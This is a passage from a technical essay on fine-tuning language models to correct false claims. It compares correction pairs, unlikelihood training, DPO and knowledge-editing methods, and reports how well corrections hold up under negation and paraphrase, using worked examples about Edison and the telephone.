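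Zhang and colleagues trained the models only on affirmative sentences. If a model learns denials in the same shallow way, training on "Edison did not invent the telephone" would also make "telephone" more probable after "Edison invented the". These results make this bad case from the made-up example plausible, but they don't show that it happens. Correction pairs, unlike these texts, put the denial after a question, where the model has less to learn about which words go together.

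The results are also a reason for caution about the replacement fact, which is normally a direct statement. A model could learn to answer "Bell" to one question about the telephone and still be unable to use the fact when asked what Bell is known for. Zhang and colleagues found a partial remedy. They traced the co-occurrences mainly to the middle layers of the network and the usable facts to the lowest third. After they reset the upper two-thirds to their original weights and trained again on the same direct statements, accuracy on multiple choice rose from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent.

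### How current models handle negation

Some current models handle "not" well when they only have to judge a sentence. In *Represented but misread* (2026), versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 with only pre-training judged negated statements about geography perfectly. Two other models answered poorly before fine-tuning, even though a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could already separate true statements from false ones almost without error. Supervised fine-tuning brought their answers up to the level of the probe. In Apertus 1.5 8B, for example, the sensitivity of the answers, where 0 means chance, rose from −0.88 to 4.54.

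This improves the prospects for correction pairs, because it shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to combine a fact with a negation in its answers. Earlier studies also found that training can help models handle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or were less sensitive, and only instruction tuning helped. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used extra training tasks to improve results on a test of reasoning with negation by 1.8 to 9.1 per cent. But on the 2026 benchmark, accuracy on sentences with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not".

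Models do worse when they have to produce an answer that respects the negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that eight models answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Between 37 and 71 per cent of the answers stayed the same, depending on the model. The figure was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) had described the same failure in models that knew the answer to the original question, and called it negation blindness.

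People seldom ask such questions, so these rates do not measure how often a model makes the mistake in ordinary use. But they are evidence against the premise that a model will avoid asserting a link it can recognize as false. In the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, the models could identify exactly which answer they had to exclude, yet repeated it more often when they were more confident of it. GPT-3 failed in a similar way on the question about tigers' eggs from Hu and colleagues.

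#### Suppressing the old answer and building a new one

Two studies from 2026 examined how models process "not" internally. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, where guessing would give 50. Yet in at least 95 per cent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the balance towards the right answer, though often by too little to change which answer ranked higher.

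Zhou and colleagues traced many of the failures to attention modules in the later layers, which promote words that often occur with the concept, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". When they switched these modules off, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69 per cent. The learned association and the negation are thus both active in the model, and the output depends on which is stronger. A correction could strengthen the processing of "not" without weakening the association.

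Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the model handles "not Y" by suppressing Y or by representing what remains once Y is excluded. They found evidence of both in Llama 3.1 8B, but more for representing what remains. The middle layers promoted words related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80 per cent of the examples, and suppressed words related to Y in just over 30 per cent. Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In the models they examined, negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote a default alternative, such as Paris when the question asks for a city.

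Differences in the prompts may explain part of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues named the concept to exclude, which often had a natural opposite, whereas in Yoon and colleagues' prompts the model had to infer which answer was ruled out. In both accounts, the model needs an alternative to the rejected answer. "Not a gas" suggests a solid or a liquid, but "not Edison" doesn't suggest anyone in particular, which is another reason to include the replacement fact.

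Telling a model not to mention something can have an effect like telling people not to think of a white bear. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that the forbidden concept became more available straight after the instruction, and that longer or related text after the instruction made the effect stronger. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect, in which a suppressed concept was easier to recover from the model's activations than one that had never come up, but generally harder than one the prompt had simply mentioned.

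These two studies are about prompts, where the negation is in the model's context as it answers. Training changes the weights instead, and the denial is no longer in the context when the next user asks a question. The findings are more relevant to the rest of a corrected answer, because once the model has written "Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone", both "Thomas Edison" and "telephone" are in its context and could affect what it writes next.

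#### Training on negated questions

Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on negated questions. The training answers gave an alternative to the original answer, so the examples resemble stating a replacement fact without denying the original one. On held-out questions from the same source, the share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 58 to 97 per cent.

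But the model had mostly learned to give a stock answer. Before the training, the most common answer in each category made up about 9 per cent of its responses to negated questions on average, and afterwards about 92 per cent. When the most common answer was the one the model had to exclude, the share of changed answers fell from 34 to 19 per cent, so the model had not learned to exclude the original answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore propose a different training objective, which requires a larger change where the model is more confident.

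A set of correction pairs could have the same problem if one replacement keeps coming up. A model trained on many questions about inventions where the answer is Bell could start to name Bell for things he did not invent. Varying the replacement facts reduces this risk, as does including questions for which the answer rejected in other pairs is correct.

None of these experiments trained a model on correction pairs and measured the link before and after. A direct test would train three copies of a model, one on bare denials, one on replacement facts and one on both, and compare the probability each assigns to the false claims in sentences without a question or negation. If training on bare denials alone lowered that probability, the result would support the original argument. If the probability fell only in the copies trained on replacement facts, the replacement fact would be the useful part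 of the correction.

### The comparison with inoculation

Raza and colleagues support their proposal by comparing it to vaccination, which uses a weakened pathogen to prepare the immune system. They also compare it to psychological inoculation, which exposes people to weakened doses of misinformation, or to common misleading techniques, so that they can resist misinformation later.

In psychological inoculation, earlier exposure is meant to help people recognise and reject a misleading message when they come across it. For a language model, the closest equivalent to such a message is a user insisting on a false claim. A correction pair gives the model practice in contradicting that user. It is reasonable to hope that this practice helps, but results from people cannot show that it does, because fine-tuning changes a model by a different process.

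The comparison gives even less support to the idea that a denial weakens the link between X and Y. A model may produce an imitative falsehood in answer to a neutral question, without anyone trying to persuade it. A person can also read a refutation and reject the claim without becoming more likely to repeat it, but a model trained on the refutation becomes more likely to produce each of its words in that context, including the names in the false claim.

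It is also unclear what corresponds to a vaccine's weakened pathogen. A low dose, in Raza and colleagues' sense, has fewer false claims, but each claim is just as strong. Loss masking comes closer to weakening the claims themselves, but a developer who trains on whole documents doesn't use it.

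## Training methods that lower the probability of a false answer

A correction pair lowers the probability of a false answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of a denial and a replacement fact. Other methods include the false answer in the loss and lower its probability directly. Researchers use the term "negative example" both for a denial that the model learns to write, such as "Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone", and for a false answer that training makes less probable, such as "Edison invented it in 1877". A developer who confuses the two could train a model to assert the falsehood.

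The calculations below use the prompt "Who received the telephone patent in 1876?", with "Bell" as the preferred answer and "Edison" as the dispreferred one. As in the earlier made-up example, the model starts with probabilities of 66.5 per cent for Edison, 24.5 for Bell and 9.0 for Gray.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty on unwanted tokens to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For the patent question, the loss is

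L = −log p(Bell | x) − α log(1 − p(Edison | x))

Here x is the prompt, p is the probability the model gives to a name, and α is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is near zero when the model gives Edison a low probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, so they could take the unwanted tokens from the preceding text. A developer who is training a correction has to supply the false answer.

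The penalty also affects names that do not appear in the loss. The ordinary loss pushes Gray's logit down by his probability, p(Gray). With the penalty, the downward push becomes

p(Gray) × [1 − α p(Edison) / (1 − p(Edison))]

If α is 1 and Edison's probability is above one half, the term in brackets is negative and Gray's logit goes up. The table shows the push on each logit at the start of training.

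| Name | Ordinary loss | With the penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | +0.76 | +1.24 |
| Edison | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| Gray | −0.09 | +0.09 |

Bell still gains far more than Gray. But an error with a probability above one half is a typical target for correction, and penalising it slightly raises the probability of every other wrong answer. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises this form of unlikelihood training for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens.

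Minimising log p(Edison) directly pushes Edison's logit down with strength 1 − p(Edison), which grows as Edison becomes less probable, whereas the push from the unlikelihood penalty, α p(Edison), shrinks towards zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried direct minimisation on summarisation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and the model wrote the word "when" over and over. They call this baseline "unlikelihood", although its loss differs from that of Welleck and colleagues.

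### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues give an example that also applies to correction pairs. A model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on preference pairs, each of which has a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. For the patent question, the loss is

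L = −log σ( β log [π(Bell | x) / π_ref(Bell | x)] − β log [π(Edison | x) / π_ref(Edison | x)] )

- π is the probability under the model in training.
- π_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

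At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of Bell's probability to Edison's rises above its value in the reference model. The size of each update also depends on a weight, which starts at one half and shrinks as this ratio rises. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

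DPO has difficulty reversing a ranking that the reference model gets wrong, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). If d is the log of the ratio of Edison's probability to Bell's in the reference model, Bell overtakes Edison only when the loss falls below −log σ(βd). In the example, d is 1, so with β at 0.1 the loss only has to fall to 0.64. But log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so a long correction can start out far less probable than a short false answer. If d is 20, with the same β, the loss has to fall to 0.13.

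### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of one answer does not determine which other answer becomes more likely. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers change relative to each other, so different outcomes can have the same loss.

| Outcome | Bell | Edison | Gray | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 0.69 |
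| Bell doubles, Edison halves | 48.9% | 33.3% | 17.8% | 0.63 |
| Bell halves, Edison falls to an eighth | 12.2% | 8.3% | 79.4% | 0.63 |

In the last row the model has stopped answering "Edison" and now usually answers "Gray", which is also false.

If training could adjust each name's logit separately, DPO would not lead there. It would raise Bell's logit, lower Edison's by the same amount and leave Gray's alone. But a language model computes each logit by multiplying a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a vector W for the token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that DPO moves the hidden state in the direction W(Bell) − W(Edison). This changes the logit of any other token z in proportion to

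W(z) · [W(Bell) − W(Edison)]

If the two answers have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and the difference may point more towards some third token than towards Bell.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. They first fine-tuned small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO to make them prefer "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from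 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained instead.

The effect also occurred with full answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar hidden states prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. Overlap in wording did not reliably identify the harmful pairs. A developer therefore needs to measure how similar "Edison invented the telephone" and "Edison did not invent the telephone" are in the model before judging whether they are safe to use as a pair.

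Probability can also move to a wrong answer when the rejected answer was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of the probability that a rejected answer loses in training goes to whichever other answer was already the most probable. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer was less probable before training. The next table shows one step of minimising the log-probability of a single name, with a step size of 1 on the logits.

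| Name pushed down | Edison | Bell | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Edison | 53.7% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| Gray | 78.8% | 19.0% | 2.2% |

Lowering the probability of "Edison" raises the probability of "Bell" most, but only because "Bell" was the second most likely answer. If "Gray" had been second, its probability would have risen most. Lowering the probability of "Gray", a wrong answer the model seldom gives, raises the probability of the misconception, "Edison", and lowers that of "Bell".

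Experiments on other tasks show similar shifts. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning made the preferred answers more probable, whereas DPO made every type of answer the researchers tracked less probable and moved the probability to the model's top choice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and dispreferred answers both became less probable on average over a test set. According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, this can happen when DPO runs for too long on answers that the model did not generate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in models that process images and text to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that already had a low probability. *SPS* (2026) reports squeezing in reinforcement learning.

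### Plausible wrong answers

Squeezing is a reason to choose false answers that the model is likely to give. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, provide further evidence for this choice. They trained two adapters on the same base model, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. Each adapter learned to produce its answers in the ordinary way. The wrong answers count against a candidate only at test time, when each candidate answer a receives the score

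score(a) = log p₊(a | question) − log p₋(a | question)

where p₊ comes from the model trained on correct answers and p₋ from the one trained on wrong answers. Suppose p₊ is 0.40 for Edison and 0.35 for Bell, so that ordinary fine-tuning would choose Edison. If p₋ is 0.60 for Edison and 0.05 for Bell, their scores are −0.4 and 1.9, and Bell wins.

Hamdan and Yuret tested this likelihood-ratio model, which they call Likra, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the right continuation of a text. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral 7B.

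| Training | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Correct answers only | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| Correct and wrong answers (Likra) | 81.2% | 96.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas each doubling of the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the model trained on correct answers with the base model. They argue that the base model must already have had the knowledge, because so few wrong answers can't supply much of it.

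Wrong options from the same question worked best as negative examples. Answers to other science questions helped less, but even unrelated text from HellaSwag brought accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 70 per cent. Training on correct answers alone hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers to the test questions. Correction pairs may have the same weakness, since they use the same kind of loss.

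Part of the gain may come from the format of the tests, because the model trained on wrong answers could learn how test writers phrase incorrect options, much as a simple classifier could exploit negations in TruthfulQA. Generating text is also hard with two models whose scores have to be subtracted. For now, Likra is better suited to ranking candidate answers, for example to find plausible errors for a preference pair, than to replacing correction pairs in a chatbot.

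### Pairs made from the model's own answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, compared training on correct answers alone with training on preference pairs. They asked a model short factual questions in Chinese, sampled eight varied answers to each and had a verifier check them against a reference answer. They then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question for DPO. The test questions were separate from the training questions.

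The table below shows the results for Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model. The last column is the average change over six benchmarks of factual accuracy and general ability.

| Training of Baichuan1 | Accuracy on factual questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | – |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | 51.3% | +1.29 |
| DPO on its own answers, small set | 57.4% | +3.90 |
| DPO on its own answers, full set | 58.3% | +4.97 |
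| DPO with an added fine-tuning term | 57.2% | +4.09 |

DPO did better than fine-tuning, even with less training data. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that a model benefits from training on what to avoid as well as what to produce.

Accuracy depended heavily on where the answers came from. When the preferred answers were reference answers written by GPT-4 and the dispreferred ones were Baichuan1's own errors, accuracy fell to 5.4 per cent. When GPT-4 wrote both kinds of answer, it was 49.1 per cent, so the reference answers alone can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both answers need to come from the same distribution. Otherwise the model can reduce the loss by learning differences in style instead of facts.

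This failure is a serious concern for anyone turning correction pairs into preference pairs. The obvious method is to use the verified correction as the preferred answer and the model's false answer as the dispreferred one, which is close to the combination that failed. Sampling both answers from the model avoids the mismatch, but this only works if the model sometimes gives the right answer.

### Suppressing a stored fact with denials

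*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses negative examples to make a model stop giving an answer it has learned. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a negative example may be a denial, "The capital of France is not Paris", or a false substitute, "The capital of France is Lyon". LUNE trains a LoRA adapter on these examples with the loss −log p(negative example | prompt). Minimising this loss raises the probability of the negative examples, although Liu and colleagues describe it as reducing that probability. LUNE is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on denials and substitutes, and it lowers the probability of the original answer only by making these alternatives more likely.

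Their comparison includes methods that directly lower the probability of the original answer. Gradient ascent raises the loss on that answer, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to prefer other answers to it. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model no longer gave the original answer, as a range across four data sets.

| Training | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
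|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.9–74.2% | 61.0–66.8% |
| Irrelevant examples | 72.0–76.8% | 65.9–69.3% |
| NPO | 82.1–87.6% | 74.6–79.2% |
| LUNE | 88.5–91.8% | 79.4–83.9% |

The negative examples account for only part of these scores, because training on irrelevant text also scored above 70 per cent on the original prompts. LUNE scored about 15 percentage points higher than irrelevant text on the original prompts and about 14 points higher on the paraphrases, so most of the examples' effect survived rewording. Liu and colleagues included reworded examples in the training, which may have helped. They caution that some rephrasings could still bring back the original answer.

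The test does not require a correct answer. A model that learned to say "Lyon" would pass, even though it had replaced a fact with a falsehood. For the Edison claim, the same measure would count "Gray" as a success.

### Choosing between correction pairs and preference pairs

The best training method depends mainly on whether the model ever gives the right answer. A developer can check by sampling about 20 answers to a question such as "When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?" None of the studies above compared the two kinds of training on questions with false presuppositions, so this advice is an inference from related tasks.

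If all 20 answers supply a date, correction pairs are the better choice, because DPO would need a preferred answer from another source, which risks a mismatch in style.

If the model sometimes denies the false premise and sometimes accepts it, preference pairs are more promising. The developer can use the model's accurate denials as preferred answers and its invented dates as dispreferred ones, but still has to check the fact that each preferred answer gives in place of the false one.

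Fine-tuning on correction pairs before DPO is worthwhile when the model starts without any correct answers but begins to produce them after fine-tuning. The developer can then sample again and build preference pairs from the model's new answers. Fine-tuning first does not always help. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 54.7 per cent with fine-tuning before DPO and 58.3 per cent with DPO alone, though their model could already produce correct answers. During DPO, the developer should track the probability of the right answer and of several false ones, because the gap between Bell (the right answer) and Edison (a false one) can widen while Gray, another false answer, becomes more probable than either.

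## Whether a correction holds when the question is reworded

No study found so far trains a model on correction pairs and then tests it on the same claims in new wordings. Raza and colleagues tested their models on 200 false claims held out of training, which measures whether corrections carry over to other claims. They argue that rejecting the trained claims "proves little" because memorisation is easy. They call for tests across different framings, but none of their three experiments rewords a trained claim.

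Two other experiments come close to testing this. LUNE, Liu and colleagues' method for suppressing a stored answer, still mostly worked on paraphrased prompts, but its training included reworded examples. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on examples whose first reasoning step is a factual correction. The share of its answers that contained a correction rose from 9.25 to 100 per cent. Even in the best set-up, which also instructed the model to correct errors, only about 80 per cent counted as factual corrections. These figures measure how often the model corrects something, not whether a particular correction holds when the question is reworded.

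Most of the evidence on rewording comes from knowledge editing, which aims to change a model's answer to one question without changing its other answers. An edit normally swaps one answer for another, such as "Bell" for "Edison", so it is more like training on the replacement fact in a correction pair than training on the denial.

### Early results from knowledge editing

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether an edit carries over to paraphrases. In one experiment, they took a BERT model that labelled claims as true or false and flipped one label at a time, whether or not the original label was right. They made the paraphrases by translating each claim into another language and back. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with KnowledgeEditor, a second network that learns to predict the weight changes that will make a given edit.

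| Method | Edited claim changed | Paraphrases changed | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer only | 100.0% | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning the first layer always changed the label of the edited claim, but it changed the labels of fewer than half of the paraphrases. Fine-tuning every layer changed the labels of nearly all the paraphrases, but it also changed 13 per cent of the predictions that should have stayed the same.

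Part of the reason may be that the researchers stopped fine-tuning as soon as the edited claim had its new label. To use made-up figures, BERT might give the original label a probability of 0.70 for the claim and 0.90 for a paraphrase. If training lowers both by 0.25, the probability for the claim falls to 0.45 and its label changes, but the probability for the paraphrase falls only to 0.65 and its label stays the same. A developer who stops training on correction pairs as soon as the model answers correctly could get the same result.

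Simple fine-tuning did much better in a second experiment, on question answering. Training only the first layer carried the new answer over to 90 per cent of machine-made paraphrases and 94 per cent of those written by people. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the machine-made paraphrases scored lower because some did not mean quite the same as the original. So a narrow edit can carry over to paraphrases, and a low score can come from inaccurate paraphrases as well as from a bad edit.

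The last row of the table is often relevant to people who want to add paraphrases to their training data, but the method it describes is slightly different. KnowledgeEditor was trained with paraphrases while it learned how to edit in general, then received only one wording for each new edit. The result shows that a system can learn to make edits that generalise. A developer of correction pairs would instead include several wordings of each claim in the training data.

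### Tests with freely written answers

The usual test in knowledge editing uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after reading the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose the correct answer is "Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone", but the model would write "Thomas Edison invented it in 1877". The model gets "did" wrong. The test then supplies "did", and the model can easily continue with "not invent the telephone". It scores six words out of seven, or 86 per cent, although its own answer would have been false.

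Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with a more realistic one, in which the model writes its own answer until it stops and another language model judges whether the answer is right. They applied six editing methods to three open models, one edit at a time, though one method did not work on one of the models. They used ordinary factual questions from their own data set, QAEdit, and kept only those the model had answered wrongly before the edit. One edit trains on "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and its paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The table averages the results over methods and models.

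| Data set | Trained wording, usual test | Paraphrase, usual test | Trained wording, free answer | Paraphrase, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 77.9% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 79.2% | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 40.5% | 55.7% | 28.3% |

On QAEdit, most of the failures in the realistic test occur even with the trained wording, and rewording the question lowers accuracy by only four more points. The pattern is the same on ZsRE. But on CounterFact, accuracy on paraphrases is only about half of the accuracy on the trained wording, so how well corrections hold under rewording depends heavily on the data set.

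The averages also include two methods that almost always failed in the realistic test. The fine-tuning method, which is closer to training on correction pairs, did better. On QAEdit it answered 56 to 61 per cent of the trained questions correctly, depending on the model, and 50 to 58 per cent of the paraphrases. If correction pairs behave like these edits, a developer should worry at least as much about whether the correction appears in a freely written answer as about whether it holds when the question is paraphrased.

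The text around a question can also affect whether a correction holds. When Yang and colleagues put task instructions before the trained questions, still using teacher forcing, the fine-tuning method's score in Llama 3 8B fell from 100 to 93.7 per cent. The score of GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights and looks them up, fell from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent. A correction meant for a chatbot therefore needs testing with the instructions the chatbot normally receives.

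A correction can be less likely to hold when a statement is turned into a question than when a few words change. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines Dream and LLaDA, two models that generate text by filling in words over several rounds instead of strictly left to right. The researchers used a statement to edit each fact, then asked about it in an ordinary question. Dream still answered 55.4 per cent of these questions wrongly and LLaDA 67.5 per cent, even with an editing method designed to help edits carry over. Left-to-right models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to write correction pairs as questions if users will ask questions.

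#### High scores on paraphrases can come from a shortcut

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect scores on paraphrased questions, but its other results support a less favorable explanation for those scores. The researchers edited invented facts into several models, then tested the models on paraphrases and two other kinds of question. The first kind concerned the same subject but was unrelated to the edited fact. After an edit that moves Edison's birthplace to Paris, for example, a model might also say that he died in Paris. The second kind required the edited fact and another fact, such as which country Edison was born in.

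The table compares fine-tuning with ROME, a method that changes a single layer involved in recalling facts. The second column gives the share of unrelated questions for which the model preferred the edited answer to the right one, so lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy score, out of 100, that another language model assigned to free-form answers in an ordinary chat.

| Model | Paraphrases | Edited answer given to unrelated questions | Two-step questions in chat |
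|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 88.2% | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROME | 99.2% | 57.4% | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unedited | 13.0% | 6.3% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 98.2% | 91.7% | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ROME | 98.6% | 67.3% | 65.8 |

The fine-tuned models gave the new answer to almost every paraphrase, but they also gave it to about nine in ten unrelated questions about the same subject. Much of their success on paraphrases could therefore come from a crude rule, "when this name appears, give that answer". Similarly, a model trained on a correction pair could learn to deny whatever the user assumes about Edison, and it would then reject the false claim in any number of paraphrases of the telephone question.

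The two-step questions are harder to answer by a shortcut, because the right answer differs from the edited one. On them, ROME did much better than fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5 did better than the older Llama model. Ye and colleagues argue that a model with good reasoning can apply an edited fact one step at a time in a chat, even when it fails to complete a sentence that needs both facts at once. Scores for ROME in Qwen3.5 were mostly all or nothing, as 56.7 per cent of the answers got full marks and 24.2 per cent got none. The average score can therefore be good even when a sizeable group of corrections has no effect on such questions.

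### Why training on several wordings helps

The training loss depends only on the prompts in the training data. Ye and colleagues point out that many different models can fit those prompts equally well and still disagree about every other prompt, a problem known as non-identifiability. For the Edison pair, at least three rules would produce the denial:

| Rule the model might learn | Fits the trained question | Fits added paraphrases | Fits an added question about how Edison improved the telephone |
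|---|---|---|---|
| Deny when this exact question appears | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deny when "Edison" and "telephone" appear together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deny when the question assumes that Edison invented the telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When training uses only one wording of a question, the loss does not favor the third rule over the other two. Paraphrases rule out the first rule, because a model that follows it has a high loss on them. Only a question with a true premise can rule out the second.

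When the data don't settle which rule the model learns, details of the training method can determine it. Ye and colleagues showed this with MEMIT, an editing method related to ROME. Lowering one of its learning rates from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced unwanted answers more than an elaborate variant designed to reduce them, even though the original setting fitted the edits just as well. Training loss doesn't show such differences, so two runs that look equally successful still need separate tests on new wordings.

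A correction can also carry over from a single wording, because a model often processes two versions of a question in a similar way. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, make direct use of this. Their editor records which internal features were most active when it learned an edit. For each new question it then computes

overlap = (active features shared with the stored edit) / (active features per question)

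If two questions share 80 of 100 active features, their overlap is 0.8. When the overlap is above a set threshold, the editor treats the new question as a rewording and applies the edit; otherwise, the model answers as it did before. Wang and colleagues found that paraphrases and unrelated questions had clearly different overlaps, so a threshold can separate them. Ordinary fine-tuning has no explicit threshold, but a change in the weights has a similar effect on questions that activate similar features. A paraphrase that activates quite different features is less likely to benefit, but adding a similar paraphrase to the training data makes the correction more likely to carry over.

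De Cao and colleagues write the aim of training with paraphrases as a constrained problem:

minimise Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) over all x̂ in P(x), subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m

P(x) is the set containing the original question x and its paraphrases, a is the new answer, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the edit. C measures how much the model's predictions on other inputs have changed, and m is the largest change allowed. The sum favours edits that work for every wording, and the limit keeps the model from giving the new answer to every question. Training on correction pairs has no such limit, so the ordinary examples in the training mixture have to keep the model's other predictions from changing too much.

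#### How much evidence there is for adding paraphrases

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of paraphrases most systematically, but did not test the model on new rewordings. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 facts that it had not known, with 0, 1 or 10 paraphrases of each question. They then asked the training questions again to check whether the model had learned the facts. At 3,000 facts, it had learned 98 per cent without paraphrases, 97 per cent with one and 99 per cent with ten.

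The models trained with paraphrases learned faster per pass through the data. But with ten paraphrases, each pass contains eleven times as many examples, so some of that speed comes from more training. Pletenev and colleagues cite research by Allen-Zhu and Li on how language models store and manipulate knowledge to explain why paraphrases should help. On their account, a model that learns a fact from one simple sentence learns it without "inner structure", whereas varied wordings connect the fact to what the model already knows. Their own experiment does not test this explanation, because a model that had only memorised the sentence would also have passed.

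Adding paraphrases also raises the share of correction pairs in the training data. Ten paraphrases of each of the 1,611 false claims in the immunization corpus, plus the originals, would make 17,721 correction pairs. With the same 30,609 true examples, their share would rise from 5 to about 37 per cent. Alternatively, each pass through the data could use a different wording. The immunization recipe makes three passes, so the model could see three wordings of every claim without more examples per pass.

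Language models can write the paraphrases, but someone has to check them. Pletenev and colleagues prompted a larger Llama model to rephrase each question 200 times. Two hundred versions of the Edison question could easily include "When did Edison develop his telephone?" A flat denial would mislead a reader who took that to mean his improved transmitter. The paraphrases should also differ in form, since Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's false rejections to about 250 denials in a single question format.

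### The reversal curse

A language model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A person who learns that the capital of Andoria is Copperton can usually also say which country Copperton is the capital of. A language model has to make a different prediction for each question, and training on one sentence may improve only one of those predictions.

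Zhang, Li and Wu trained models on facts about invented places. A model trained on direct statements of the facts missed almost half of the reversed questions, while one trained on texts that only implied the facts answered nearly all of them correctly. A developer may therefore be able to reduce these failures by changing how the training text presents a fact.

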